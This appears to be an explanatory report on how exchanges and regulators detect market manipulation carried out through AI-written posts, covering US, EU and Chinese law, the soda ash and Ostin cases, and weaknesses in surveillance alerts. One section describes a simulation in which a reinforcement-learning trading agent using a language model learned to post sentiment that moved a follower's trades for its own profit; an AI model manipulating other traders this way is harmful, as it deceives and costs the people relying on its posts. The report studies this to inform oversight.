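# Can Exchange Market Surveillance Detect Manipulation Carried Out Through AI-Written Commentary?

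## How markets are watched, and what manipulation by commentary is

Market surveillance is the monitoring of orders, trades and related information by exchanges, regulators and brokers to find market abuse. *Why Innovation and Resilience are Critical to Protecting Market Integrity* (Sio, 2024) identifies the two main abuses as insider dealing, which is trading on confidential information, and market manipulation. One form of manipulation requires little more than a brokerage account and an audience. A trader buys an asset, publishes persuasive posts about it, and sells to the people who believe them. A language model can now write those posts.

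Exchange market surveillance can partly detect manipulation carried out through AI-written commentary. It covers trades well, but it covers only some of the posts and is poor at linking the two. US regulators hold a record of nearly every order in shares. The posts, however, are on platforms that no market regulator runs, some of them in private chat groups, and the name on a social media profile may not match the name on a brokerage account. An investigator who links the posts to the trades must still show that the posts were false or misleading, and usually something about what their author knew.

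### Who watches what

An exchange monitors its own order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell on that venue, along with cancellations and completed trades. US exchanges do this partly because they are self-regulatory organisations, which must enforce the securities laws and their own rules against their members, as the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, explains. The weakness is that someone who buys on one exchange and sells on another leaves only half the pattern on each.

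The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, fills much of that gap. The exchanges have also long relied on it for surveillance and investigations. According to the SEC's *Staff Paper on Cross-Market Regulatory Coordination*, FINRA's cross-market programme covered all US share trading and about 45% of options volume. The paper is some years old, so the options figure may have changed.

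The SEC oversees both the exchanges and FINRA. FINRA's *Equity market surveillance today and path ahead*, an older speech, describes the SEC as having principal responsibility for protecting investors and running its own enforcement and examination programmes, while FINRA monitors for misconduct alongside it and the exchanges. The SEC is also the body that can assemble a whole case, covering both the trades and the posts.

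Brokers have the narrowest view of trading, but they know their customers best. FINRA (2025) explains in its annual oversight report that its Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a process for reviewing trades in its own accounts and those of its staff for signs of manipulation, and to investigate promptly what it finds. FINRA also faults firms for not watching customers closely enough. Some looked at single days when the pattern ran over several, or never compared one customer's trades with another's. Even a broker that does all of this properly sees only the orders its own customers send it, so when a trader spreads orders across three firms, each firm sees only part of the trading.

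### Names, and the power to demand records

The Consolidated Audit Trail combines US trading records in one database. It tracks each order in shares and listed options from the moment a broker receives it, through any routing, change or cancellation, to the trade. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC. Each customer has an anonymous code, which lets an analyst follow one person's trading across brokers and exchanges.

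The code has no name attached to it. On 13 January 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years for all customers, including foreign customers and companies, and approved the deletion of those already in the system. When the SEC first exempted most US individuals in 2025, it had already decided that the risk of a breach outweighed the convenience of having this information in the system. To find out who is behind a code, a regulator now looks up which brokers reported the accounts and asks them.

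That request usually goes through the "electronic blue sheets", a standard-format system from the late 1980s named after the coloured paper forms it replaced. The broker's answer includes the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. It covers only completed trades, not orders or cancellations. The regulator therefore has to match trading activity from one system with customer identities from another. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports a November 2026 proposal to bring the audit trail under the SEC's direct control. Exchanges and brokers would go on reporting substantially the same trade data, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the plan would mainly change who runs the database.

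A broker can also name someone who doesn't control the account. FINRA describes small-company share schemes that use nominee accounts, which one person holds on paper and another controls. The nominees then sell their shares to foreign omnibus accounts, where an institution pools the holdings of many clients. A US broker may see only the institution, not its clients.

FINRA has no subpoena power (*Regulatory Notice 25-11*). Its Rule 8210 lets its staff demand documents and testimony from member firms, the people who work for them, and others under its jurisdiction, wherever they are. Social media companies and anonymous posters are not members. The SEC can require records from exchanges and brokers as a matter of routine oversight, and in a formal investigation it can also subpoena people outside the industry, which matters when part of a scheme takes place on a social network.

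China, by contrast, identifies traders in its futures market from the start. (A futures contract is a standard agreement to deliver a set amount of something at a later date.) The National People's Congress' *Futures and Derivatives Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires traders to open accounts under their real names, forbids them to lend or borrow accounts, and makes them report which accounts are under common control. Exchanges and brokers must tell the regulator about any prohibited trading they discover. In a case, the regulator can copy communication and bank records, freeze property, and restrict a suspect's trading for three months, or six if the case is complicated. A person can still borrow a cousin's account, but doing so is itself an offence, which investigators can pursue before they have proved anything about prices.

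### Two ways to move a price

Trade-based manipulation moves a price, or gives a false picture of demand, through the orders and trades themselves. Suppose one person has two accounts and sells ten thousand shares from the first to the second, then back again, all afternoon. Observers see heavy trading, although the shares never change owner. These are wash trades. Section 9 of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, forbids them when their purpose is to create a misleading appearance of activity. Once an analyst knows that both accounts belong to the same person, most of the evidence is in the trading records.

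Information-based manipulation moves a price with false or misleading statements in order to profit from a position. Suppose someone buys shares in a small mining company at $1, falsely posts that it has struck lithium, and sells at $1.60 once other buyers have pushed the price up. This is called a pump and dump. The orders are genuine, because the trader and the later buyers all wanted the shares they paid for. The false statement is in the post, so a surveillance system that examines only orders will find nothing false.

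Real schemes mix the two. FINRA describes fraudsters who invite people into "investment clubs" on social media and tell them which small-company shares to buy, when, and at what price. The victims' orders probably drive the price up, and FINRA presumes that the fraudsters control accounts that sell as it rises. According to Sio, Hong Kong's securities regulator reported that a fifth of its open investigations involved pump and dumps on social media.

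### What an investigator has to show

A case of information-based manipulation can require up to four things: a false or misleading statement, a position or trade, an effect or likely effect on the price, and a state of mind. Laws differ in which of these they require. The table compares the relevant parts of section 9 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, and China's futures law. The European wording is from 2014. The regulation is still in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from June 2026.

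| Provision | Statement | Position or trade | Price | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 9(a)(4) | False or misleading on a material fact | Speaker is buying or selling, or offering to | No effect required | Purpose of inducing trades; knew, or had reasonable ground to believe, that the statement was false or misleading |
| EU, Article 12(1)(c) | Information, including rumours, that sends a false or misleading signal or props a price at an artificial level | None required | A likely effect is enough | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
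| EU, Article 12(2)(d) | An opinion, which need not be false | Position taken beforehand and not disclosed | Speaker profits from the opinion's effect on the price | No separate test in the text |
| China, Article 12(4) | False or uncertain material information | Other traders induced to trade | Effect on price or volume, or an attempt at one | No knowledge test in the text |
| China, Article 12(6) | Public comment, forecast or recommendation, which need not be false | A reverse trade or other related activity | Effect on price or volume, or an attempt at one | No knowledge test in the text |
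| China, Article 16 | Fabricated, false or misleading information | None required | Disruption of the market | No knowledge test in the text |

The American provision, section 9, has the strictest requirements about the speaker and the weakest about the effect on the market. The speaker must have been buying or selling while making a statement they had reason to think was false, but the statement can break the law even if it has no effect on the market. Investors who sue for their losses must have traded at a price affected by a wilful violation. They must sue within one year of discovering the facts and within three years of the violation. US authorities can also use section 10(b), the general anti-fraud provision.

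Under Article 12(1)(c), the European rule on false information, a person can commit manipulation without holding a position. Records of the speaker's trades can therefore help show motive, but they are not strictly necessary. In an American case under section 9(a)(4), by contrast, the trades are part of the offence.

Read literally, the word "uncertain" in the Chinese text could cover a rumour that nobody had confirmed at the time, even if it later turned out to be true. Article 12(6) is aimed at people who recommend one thing and trade the opposite, and on its face it applies whether or not the recommendation was any good. Fines for manipulation run from one to ten times the illegal gains, or from 1 million to 10 million yuan where the gains are smaller than 1 million or there are none. Spreading false information under Article 16 carries the same multiple with a lower floor. The law covers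 futures and derivatives, including soda ash futures, the market in one of the known cases of AI-written posts. A separate statute covers shares.

State of mind is usually the hardest of the four to establish, because investigators have to infer it from messages, timing and money. The phrases "reasonable ground to believe" and "ought to have known" make this easier, because a trader who ignored obvious signs cannot escape liability by saying they never checked.

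### Honest opinions from people with a stake

It is legal to own an asset and say that you think its price will rise, as fund managers do on television every day. Some investors do the reverse. They find what they believe is fraud in a company's accounts, sell the shares short (which makes money if the price falls), and publish their findings. If they are right, other investors learn of the fraud and the share price becomes more accurate. Few people would spend months reading a company's accounts if the law stopped them from profiting from what they found.

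The three laws each permit some sincere commentary, but under different conditions. Section 9(a)(4) requires a falsehood about a material fact, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not an offence under it. Article 12(2)(d) of the European regulation covers sincere opinions, but only where the speaker hid a position and then profited. A speaker who discloses the conflict of interest "in a proper and effective way" at the time of speaking falls outside that clause. China's Article 12(6) is the strictest. A commentator who urges people to buy while selling risks breaching it even if every word is sincere, though one who buys, says so and holds is much safer.

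An honest short seller and a manipulator can both take a position, publish a post, and profit when the price moves. They differ in whether the post was true, whether they disclosed the position, and what they believed, but order records contain none of this information. The pattern is a reason to investigate further, but treating it as proof would lead to accusations against many honest analysts.

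AI authorship does not change the legal position much either. None of the provisions in the table depends on who or what composed the words, and the European text covers information spread through the media, the internet "or by any other means". China's futures law requires traders to report computer-generated trading to the exchange, but that rule applies to orders, not commentary. FINRA calls its rules "technologically neutral", meaning that they apply to a broker using generative AI as they would to a broker using any other tool. These market abuse provisions do not forbid an investor from asking a language model to tidy up or translate an honest analysis.

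Careless cases are harder to judge. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and a trader might publish a claim about a contract or discovery without knowing that the model invented it. Whether that is manipulation probably depends on how easily the trader could have checked the claim. If the test is what the trader ought to have known, not having written the claim is a weak defense, particularly for someone who sold as the price rose.

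### What language models change

The pump and dump is much older than language models. Sio traces it back to boiler rooms, offices full of salespeople pressing strangers to buy over the telephone, and then to social media, which let the same pitch reach thousands more people. Each step reduced the labour per victim. Language models reduce it again, because one person can now produce, at almost no cost, as much plausible text as used to take a staff.

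The wording of commentary matters more to a surveillance team than its volume. People running many accounts by hand tend to repeat themselves, and repeated text is one of the clearer coordination signals (evidence that several accounts are acting together). A model can avoid this repetition by wording the same claim in many ways. It can also write in many languages, so a campaign about a share listed in one country may run among investors in another, where the exchange's analysts are not reading the commentary.

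It is less clear how much of this is already happening. Sio writes of "widespread evidence" that fraudsters use generative AI for fake messages and images in these schemes, but gives no count. FINRA is more cautious and lists AI-enabled fraud among emerging threats it knows of through its partnerships, separately from the threats it has observed against its members. Its examples are imposter websites, forged identity documents, deepfake audio and video, and malicious software, and do not include commentary about shares.

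The manipulator still has to buy before the posts and sell after them through a brokerage account, and those orders go into the same records as before. More posts do not necessarily bring in more buyers, because readers have limited attention and posts that nobody believes will not move a price. Ordinary investors also use the same models to write up their own ideas, so a sudden increase in fluent, similar-sounding posts about a stock may only mean that the stock is popular.

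## Known cases of AI-written posts combined with trades

As of early December 2026, only one published penalty is known to involve both AI-written posts and trades by the person who posted them. It came from a Chinese decision about soda ash futures. There may be others, because regulators have little reason under market abuse law to record whether a person or a model wrote a false statement. The remaining, weaker evidence includes AI-written rumours with no reported trades behind them, American litigation over a share that promoters allegedly pushed with deepfake videos, and a simulation.

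### The soda ash articles

On 28 November 2023, a 26-year-old private investor named Sun published four similar articles on Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. He falsely reported that a boiler had failed at an Inner Mongolian producer of soda ash (sodium carbonate, a raw material for glass), that production had stopped, and that repairs would take at least six months. Two days later he published thirteen more articles, falsely claiming that an earthquake had damaged the producer's plant.

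The Sichuan office of China's securities regulator disclosed its decision against Sun on 3 August 2026. The China Securities Journal (中国证券报) reported it in detail in *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026). ("Little essays" in the title is market slang for rumours written up as posts.) Sun had taken rumours about the company from the internet and used an AI tool to turn them into articles. He traded soda ash futures in the same period and made about 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) after fees. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan, a total of about 485,000 yuan.

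The audience was small. By the day after publication, the first four articles had 2,061 reads in total and the later thirteen had 6,733. One article accounted for 85% of the reads in the first batch. In the second batch, the most popular article had 2,219 reads and the other twelve averaged fewer than 400 each.

AI seems to have let Sun write posts faster without disguising them. He published the thirteen earthquake articles in 42 minutes, which would be hard to do by hand. But the articles resembled one another and all came from one account, so anyone who looked at the account would have noticed the repetition. *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五，“95后”个人投资者被没收全部所得还罚款四十万元* (Wang Yandan 王砚丹, 2026) describes another investor who spread a false story about soda ash in 2023. The story did not require a language model. He took a genuine news report about the regulation of iron ore and replaced the key words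 with "soda ash". He was fined 200,000 yuan.

### How the case came to light

Investors used the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's question-and-answer site for listed companies to ask the company about Sun's articles. An investor also reported Sun through 12386, the securities regulator's complaints line. Later the company had a law firm write to Sun, accusing him of publishing false articles and videos since 2023 and demanding that he stop.

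Press accounts of the decision present these complaints as signs that the articles had spread and misled people. They do not identify what started the investigation. The hotline report is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess. The accounts mention no surveillance alert, though one may still have played a part.

Sun argued that the investigation had taken too long. The regulator replied that it had discovered the violation within two years, as the rules on penalties require, and had issued its formal notice of a case on 22 January 2026. By then the articles were nearly 26 months old. A false report of a plant shutdown can affect a futures price within hours, so however the regulator learned of the case, the formal process came too late to protect anyone trading at the time.

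To prove the case, the regulator needed evidence about both the posts and the trades. Wang lists a record of Sun's interview, platform data, written explanations and futures account records. The company's lawyers had addressed their letter to Sun, which suggests the company could link him to the Baijiahao account without seeing his trades. Once the regulator had his name too, China's real-name rule would have made his trading account easy to find.

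### A story about a company, a trade in a commodity

Sun's articles were about a company, but he reportedly traded soda ash futures. If a large producer stops work for six months, soda ash should become scarcer and its futures price should rise. The producer's shares should fall, since it has less to sell. An analyst who suspected a false story about a listed company would naturally start with trading in its shares, and could have found nothing unusual there. The investors also sent their questions to a site run by a stock exchange, while the trades took place on a futures market.

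It is doubtful whether the articles moved the price at all. Sun argued that they had no real effect on the market and that his profit did not come from them. In the China Securities Journal's account, the regulator replied that he had disrupted the normal flow of information in the futures market, and that profits from trading while spreading false information count as illegal gains. The reply, as reported there, included no evidence about prices. Wang's summary describes a complete causal chain behind the profit, but the fuller account of the regulator's reasons contains no such finding.

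The regulator did not need to prove that the posts moved the price, because it applied Article 16 of the futures law, under which disruption of the market is enough. The case therefore establishes that Sun combined AI-written commentary with trades, but not that the combination worked. It seems quite possible that Sun made money on a price move that would have happened anyway, since the posts had fewer than 9,000 reads in total.

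### AI-written rumours with no reported trades

On 20 May 2026, another internet user in Sichuan published an article of about 3,000 Chinese characters on China's stock market, written with a large language model. *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (Xinhua 新华网, 2026) reports that the article contained misleading market predictions and made-up changes to stamp duty and to the rules on selling shares the day they are bought. Local police imposed an administrative penalty on the user, and the article was removed.

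Police concluded that the motive was income from online traffic. The report mentions no trades, so order records would probably not have helped to find the author. The text might not have revealed the motive, because Sun's articles and this one were all AI-written, false and likely to alarm investors. A reader could not have told from the words which author had a position in the market. A surveillance team that treated every false AI-written article as part of a trading scheme would spend much of its time investigating people who only wanted clicks.

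The Beijing office of the securities regulator dealt with a less clear-cut case in May 2026. In August 2025, a man named Feng posted a false story on the messaging service WeChat about large additional chip orders involving a listed company. A second person, Ban, rewrote the story in more exaggerated terms and posted the new version the following evening. According to JRJ (金融界), in *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), Ban pleaded that AI had generated the content, but the regulator rejected this excuse. Feng gained 119.83 yuan and was fined 200,000 yuan, while Ban gained 173.70 yuan and was fined 250,000 yuan.

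Neither JRJ nor Wang reports any trading by the pair or explains where their gains came from. The gains are small enough to have come from payments for article traffic, or from a very small trade. JRJ likens the Beijing penalties to Sun's, but without a reported trade, the Beijing case does not count as a second confirmed case of AI-written posts combined with trades.

Official totals do not show how common such schemes are. China's securities regulator handled 701 securities and futures cases in 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Securities and Futures Crackdown Yields $2.2 Billion in Penalties* (2026). A summary of the regulator's figures in GMT8 Press' *CSRC* (2026) lists 19 related to false information but does not separate out those that involved AI. Even if all 19 did, they would be less than 3% of the year's cases. The totals also include only cases that the regulator found and pursued.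 It did plan to monitor false information more closely, according to state media reports relayed in March 2025 by Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news*, which also said that AI was making such information easier to spread.

### The Ostin Technology litigation

A much larger alleged scheme concerns Ostin Technology Group, a display manufacturer that operates mainly in China and whose shares traded on Nasdaq under the symbol OST. Prosecutors, investors and the SEC have each gone to court over the scheme, but only the investors are known to allege that AI was used.

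| Proceeding | Defendants | AI in the published allegations | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal case by the Justice Department, September 2025 | Lai Kui Sen, then co-chief executive, and Yan Zhao, a financial adviser | Not mentioned in the department's announcement | Pending in December 2025 |
| Class action by seven investors, February 2026 | The company and nine officers and directors, including Sen | Deepfake videos | Applications to lead the class were due in April 2026 |
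| Civil case by the SEC, 8 December 2026 | The company and Sen | Not mentioned in a published summary of the SEC's release | Newly filed |

In *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Sen, Zhao and others transferred tens of millions of Ostin shares to fifteen associates, who paid nothing for more than 70 million of them. It says a promotional campaign then raised the price while the associates sold. Prosecutors put the proceeds at more than $110 million, of which the department had seized nearly $10 million when it announced the charges.

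The deepfake allegation appears in *Shareholder Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Ilay Gordon and six other investors filed in New York. A deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice. The investors allege that sponsored advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led to fake videos of public figures, including Elon Musk, the actress Gal Gadot and David Kostin, a Goldman Sachs strategist. Promoters also created profiles with the names, photographs and credentials of real investment advisers to draw people into WhatsApp groups.

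Some of these groups had hundreds of members. According to the investors, the organisers gave daily instructions, such as to buy Ostin between $4.50 and $5.00 and hold it. Promoters posing as ordinary members boasted about how much they had bought, and anyone who expressed doubt was immediately removed from the group. The organisers had often first recommended legitimate shares that made small profits, which gave people a reason to trust them. They also circulated a false story that a large display company was about to buy Ostin, and a 20-page market report to support it.

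Ostin's shares closed at $0.78 on 14 April 2025, reached $9.40 on the morning of 26 June and closed that day at $0.55. The indictment alleges, and the investors' complaint repeats, that one associate deposited about 6.7 million shares with a broker on 16 May, then sold 3.9 million of them between 19 May and 24 June for almost $24 million. Meanwhile, many members of the WhatsApp groups were allegedly being told to hold until 4 July. If both allegations are true, selling while members were told to hold is strong evidence of a scheme, whether or not anyone used AI.

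Prosecutors date the start of the promotion to 15 April, the day the associates received their first shares, while the investors say it was under way by 11 May at the latest. The earlier date fits the price better, since the shares had already risen to $3.12 by 2 May, four times their mid-April level. An analyst who matched the price only to posts from 11 May onwards could not explain that first rise.

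The fall on 26 June removed more than $950 million from Ostin's market value, a figure that features prominently in the lawsuit. But part of that loss fell on the associates themselves, who had received about three quarters of the company's shares and still held some of them. The SEC alleges that investors lost more than $110 million, according to *SEC Charges Ostin Technology Group Co., Ltd. and Its Former Co-CEO* (Amyot, 2026).

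### How strong is the deepfake allegation?

The investors' lawyers say they gathered information from more than 235 victims. If many of those people independently remember the same videos, the allegation is plausible. No court is known to have tested it. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention deepfakes, but this is only weak evidence against the allegation, because prosecutors can prove securities fraud without showing how a video was made.

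Even a finding for the investors would provide little evidence about AI-written commentary. They attribute the promotional videos to AI, but not the WhatsApp messages, the takeover rumour or the 20-page report, all of which people could have written without AI.

It is also unclear who wrote the messages. In Amyot's summary of the SEC's case, the people giving instructions in the chat groups are "unknown individuals". The SEC has charged Sen and the company under the parts of its main anti-fraud rule that cover fraudulent schemes, not the part that covers false statements. It can therefore probably pursue them over the share transfers and the scheme as a whole without proving who wrote each message.

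Market surveillance did contribute here. The Justice Department thanks FINRA's market abuse surveillance group for referring the matter, though it does not explain what first drew the group's attention. It could have been an alert, a victim's complaint, or the crash itself. Amyot illustrates another difficulty for surveillance. The SEC alleges that victims who followed the chat instructions unknowingly made synchronised purchases, which created a false appearance of demand. In the order records, these victims could have looked like a coordinated group of manipulators.

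### A simulated trader that could post

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) examined whether a trading program might start to manipulate through commentary without being told to. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The reward was the percentage change in the program's portfolio value. The program had no information about what its actions meant.

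The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight company shares and one exchange-traded fund over five days. About every 30 seconds, the trading program used recent orders and its own holdings to choose two numbers. The first determined how many shares to buy or sell, and the second set a mood towards the share, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then wrote a social media post in that mood, which the trading program had chosen to increase its profit.

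A second program simulated a follower. Roughly once a minute, it read a random sample of posts and used another model to label each one positive, negative or neutral, with a confidence score. It added up the scores for each label and traded according to the largest total. For example, two positive posts scoring 0.9 and 0.8 would outweigh two negative ones scoring 0.7 and 0.6, and the follower would buy. All the posts were simulated and stayed offline.

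Byrd compared two conditions, with 180 trials of each. In the first, both programs traded in the same market but the trading program could not post. In the second, its posts entered the follower's feed. The trading program's average profit rose by 50%, with gains on seven of the nine securities. Averaged across Byrd's results for each security, it rose from about $533 to $803 a day. The follower's average loss grew by 14%.

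Byrd concludes that the trading program learned to use its posts to influence the follower's trades. This is reasonable, but his figures leave room for doubt. The follower's extra loss works out at only about $2.50 a day, while the trading program gained an extra $270, so very little of the gain can have come directly from the follower. Some may have come from the replayed historical orders, since the simulation could not change them in response to a manipulated price. The program's posts were also a small part of the feed. Byrd generated the background posts from orders sampled at one hundred a minute, and the trading program added about two, so it is not obvious how its posts would often change the follower's decision.

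Some of the improvement could also be chance. With Apple shares, the program's average profit when it could post was $893, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, was $1,664. Each security had only 20 trials in each condition, and Byrd reports no test of statistical significance. Average profits fell on two securities when the program could post, including Google's shares, where the average dropped from $742 to $299.

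The results are also "in-sample", meaning that Byrd tested the program on the same hour of market data it had trained on. This makes trading look easier than it is. In an earlier test without the follower, the program averaged only about $20 when it traded on data from later the same day, which it had not seen. Byrd was studying how the two programs interact, so he did not need a trader that could beat a real market, but the 50% figure is not an estimate of what a manipulator could earn in one.

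The follower is probably the most important simplification. It gave every post equal weight, never checked who had written it, and never learned from its losses. A person who kept losing money by following the same account would probably stop, and a better trading program would learn to do the same. Byrd suggests replacing the follower with one that learns, which could show how much manipulation it takes before the follower ignores the feed. In real markets, however, new victims keep arriving, and the people in the Ostin chat groups may not have had a second chance to learn.

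The experiment shows how little a designer would have to do to create the problem. Byrd connected a profit-seeking program to a language model, gave it control over the tone, and let it post where another trader was reading. A firm could build something similar for marketing or customer updates without intending to manipulate anyone. If the program then learned to post upbeat messages before selling, investigators might find no message showing that a person had planned it.

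## Finding suspicious trading in order and trade records

Regulators usually start with order and trade records because brokers must submit them every day in a standard format. In the US, FINRA's *6830. Industry Member Data Reporting* lists what a broker must send to the Consolidated Audit Trail about each order, change, cancellation and trade. Each entry has a time stamp and an order number, so an analyst can follow the order from start to finish. The opening entry gives the order's terms, such as the share, price and quantity. A cancellation entry shows whether the customer or the broker cancelled the order.

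Brokers have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, and until the third day to correct errors. Surveillance that relies on this database therefore runs at least a few hours behind the market, and often a day. An exchange can react sooner to its own order book.

None of these entries shows why the trader placed the order. Someone who buys 5,000 shares because she is about to publish a false story about the company leaves the same record as someone who buys them to save for retirement.

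### From a pattern to an alert

A surveillance rule defines a pattern using the fields in the record. In layering, for example, a trader places several orders without wanting them filled, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.05. A trader who wants to buy cheaply bids $10.00, then enters three sell orders for 5,000 shares each at $10.06, $10.07 and $10.08. Other traders see 15,000 more shares for sale and expect the price to fall, and one of them sells to him at $10.00. He immediately cancels the three sell orders.

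A rule can catch this by searching for a participant who places several orders on one side of the book, trades on the other side, and quickly cancels the remaining orders. Whoever runs the system has to choose how many orders the rule requires, how large they must be, and how quickly they must be cancelled.

*Potential Manipulation Report* describes the monthly summary of such alerts that FINRA sends brokers about their own trading. Each alert lists the date, the share, the times of the earliest and latest orders, the best bid and offer at those times, the number of orders and the total quantity. FINRA also searches for pairs of firms where one places the misleading orders and the other gets the trade. In those alerts, FINRA replaces the other firm's name with a code that stays the same from month to month, so a broker can see that its orders keep coinciding with those of one particular firm,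 but not which firm it is.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2021) describes more than twenty practices that can indicate manipulation. The table lists the most common trading patterns and general price and volume alerts, each with an innocent activity that can look the same.

| Pattern | What the trader does | What a rule checks | Innocent lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing and layering | Places orders to mislead others, trades on the opposite side, then cancels | Cancelled orders on one side and a trade on the other, close together | A dealer who quotes prices all day and keeps updating them |
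| Wash trades and matched orders | Trades with themselves or an accomplice | Buy and sell orders of similar size, price and time, often between the same few parties | Two desks at one bank that happen to trade in opposite directions |
| Marking the close | Trades late in the day to influence the closing price | Orders near the close that are large for that market | An index fund that needs the closing price |
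| Price ramping | Buys to start or speed up a rise, then sells to those who follow | A run of purchases at rising prices, then a reversal | An investor who builds a large stake in a hurry and then changes their mind |
| Unusual price or volume | Anything, or nothing | Today's figure against the asset's own history | News, company results, or a share joining an index |

The Commission has since widened these indicators. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) clarifies that manipulation can last more or less than a trading day, particularly in thinly traded assets, and that a large change in volume can matter as well as a change in price. The regulation took effect on 5 August, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ*. Both changes are useful for detecting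 schemes that depend on posts. The alleged promotion of Ostin's shares lasted more than two months, and a rule that compared each day only with the day before could have missed much of the rise.

### A volume alert, worked through

The figures in this example are illustrative. A share trades 200,000 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60,000. Today 350,000 shares change hands. A z-score expresses the difference as a number of standard deviations:

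z = (350,000 − 200,000) ÷ 60,000 = 2.5

A rule with a threshold of 2 fires whenever volume exceeds 320,000 shares, so it fires today.

Suppose one trader bought 5,000 shares last week, published false posts about the company this morning, and sold all 5,000 to people who believed them. His sales make up 1.4% of today's volume. Without them, the total would have been 345,000 shares and the z-score about 2.4, so the alert would have fired anyway. On the day he bought, his order raised the volume by only a twelfth of a standard deviation, too little for any workable threshold to catch.

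The alert correctly shows that something unusual happened in a particular share on a particular day, but the analyst still has to work out which of the people who traded was behind it.

A lower threshold would not help much. If daily volume followed a bell curve, a threshold of 2 would flag about 2.3% of days by chance, or about 114 false alerts a day in a market with 5,000 listed companies. A threshold of 3 would cut that to about seven, but it would miss the day in the example. Real trading volume has more extreme days than a bell curve, so a threshold of 3 would probably produce well over seven false alerts a day.

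### One threshold or many

A fixed threshold is easy to explain and test. If a customer or a court asks why a trade raised an alert, the firm can point to the number. But a single threshold doesn't suit everything a firm trades. A 3% move in a day is normal for a small company's shares but very unusual for most government bonds.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, found in *Market Watch 69* (2022) that some firms used the same alert threshold for different types of asset. A threshold high enough for volatile shares will miss important moves in bonds, while one low enough for bonds will produce many useless alerts about shares. The better firms set different thresholds for different types of asset.

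FINRA reports similar problems among US brokers in *Manipulative Trading*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. Some firms set thresholds too low or too high to pick out meaningful activity, or designed them for the wrong class of security. Some did not monitor both their customers' trades and their own. Others never revisited their settings after their business, customers or markets changed. FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault, so the chapter gives little indication of how common each one is.

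Good thresholds are of little use if nobody reviews the alerts in time. FINRA found that some firms reviewed alerts late, had too few trained staff to review them, or kept no record of the reviewers' conclusions. Some also failed to combine different types of alert. A customer who triggers one alert for matched trades and another for marking the close may deserve more attention than either alert alone would justify.

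Analysts can also wrongly dismiss alerts. The FCA criticised firms that would escalate a case only if they found an obvious link between the customer and the company, or the source of the confidential information. The FCA was writing about insider dealing, but the same shortcut would be worse in a case of false commentary. Sun, the investor in the soda ash case, took his rumours from the internet, so an analyst checking whether he worked for the producer, or knew anyone who did, might well have closed the file.

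More recent evidence from the UK suggests that calibration is still difficult. According to the accountancy firm Grant Thornton's *FCA wholesale markets report aligning with FCA expectations*, the FCA found cases in which alerts generated "volume without actionable intelligence". The FCA received 3,806 reports of suspicious orders and transactions in 2025, of which 82% concerned insider dealing and about 685 concerned everything else, including every kind of manipulation. Insider dealing may be more common. It is also easier to search for, because an analyst can start from a company announcement and check who traded just before it, whereas false posts don't follow an official timetable.

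### Alerts that never fire

A firm is less likely to notice a problem when it gets too few alerts than when it gets too many. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes three firms whose surveillance systems had been failing unnoticed for years.

One firm bought a system that flagged possible insider dealing when it found both a large price move and a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the system produced no insider dealing alerts for more than three years. The firm found out only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

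Another firm built its own system to flag corporate bond trades that were followed by a sharp price move within a set period. Because of a coding mistake, the system produced an alert only if the firm also traded the bond on the day of the price move. This made no difference for bonds that traded every day. But the system would miss a customer's Monday purchase of a rarely traded bond if the price jumped on Wednesday and the firm did not trade the bond that day. The firm believed the system was working because it kept producing good alerts about other bonds. Compliance staff discovered the mistake when a colleague on the trading side reported a suspicion and they found no matching alert.

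At the third firm, the system never received the orders that some customers sent directly to one trading venue. Alerts about the firm's other business kept arriving, so the gap was easy to overlook.

Adjusting the thresholds would not have fixed any of these three systems, because two lacked data and one had faulty logic. Yet when the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested one type of surveillance model, it found that about half focused mainly on the settings. This suggests that firms most often check the part that is easiest to check, although the sample is small and the models were designed to detect a different offence, trading ahead of customers' orders.

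These failures also complicate the case for separate thresholds. The FCA encourages firms to tailor their alerts, but warns that doing so can increase the risk of a fault in any one of them. A firm with more rules also has more to test. The missing news feed is especially relevant to any system meant to detect false commentary by combining posts with trades, since it would need a working feed of both.

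Firms have not yet solved these problems. *FCA outlines focus areas for buy side and sell side firms*, the law firm Reed Smith's account of the regulator's priorities for 2026, lists incomplete data, poor calibration and weak testing among the gaps the FCA has found.

### Models that learn what is normal

A firm can train an anomaly model on past trading to flag whatever differs most from normal, instead of writing a rule for each pattern. The model might track how often an account trades, in what size, at what time of day and in which kinds of company. It can then flag combinations that no single threshold would catch. For example, a customer who has always traded in modest amounts might sell an index fund to buy shares in a tiny foreign company for the first time in ten years, on a day when trading in those shares is quiet.

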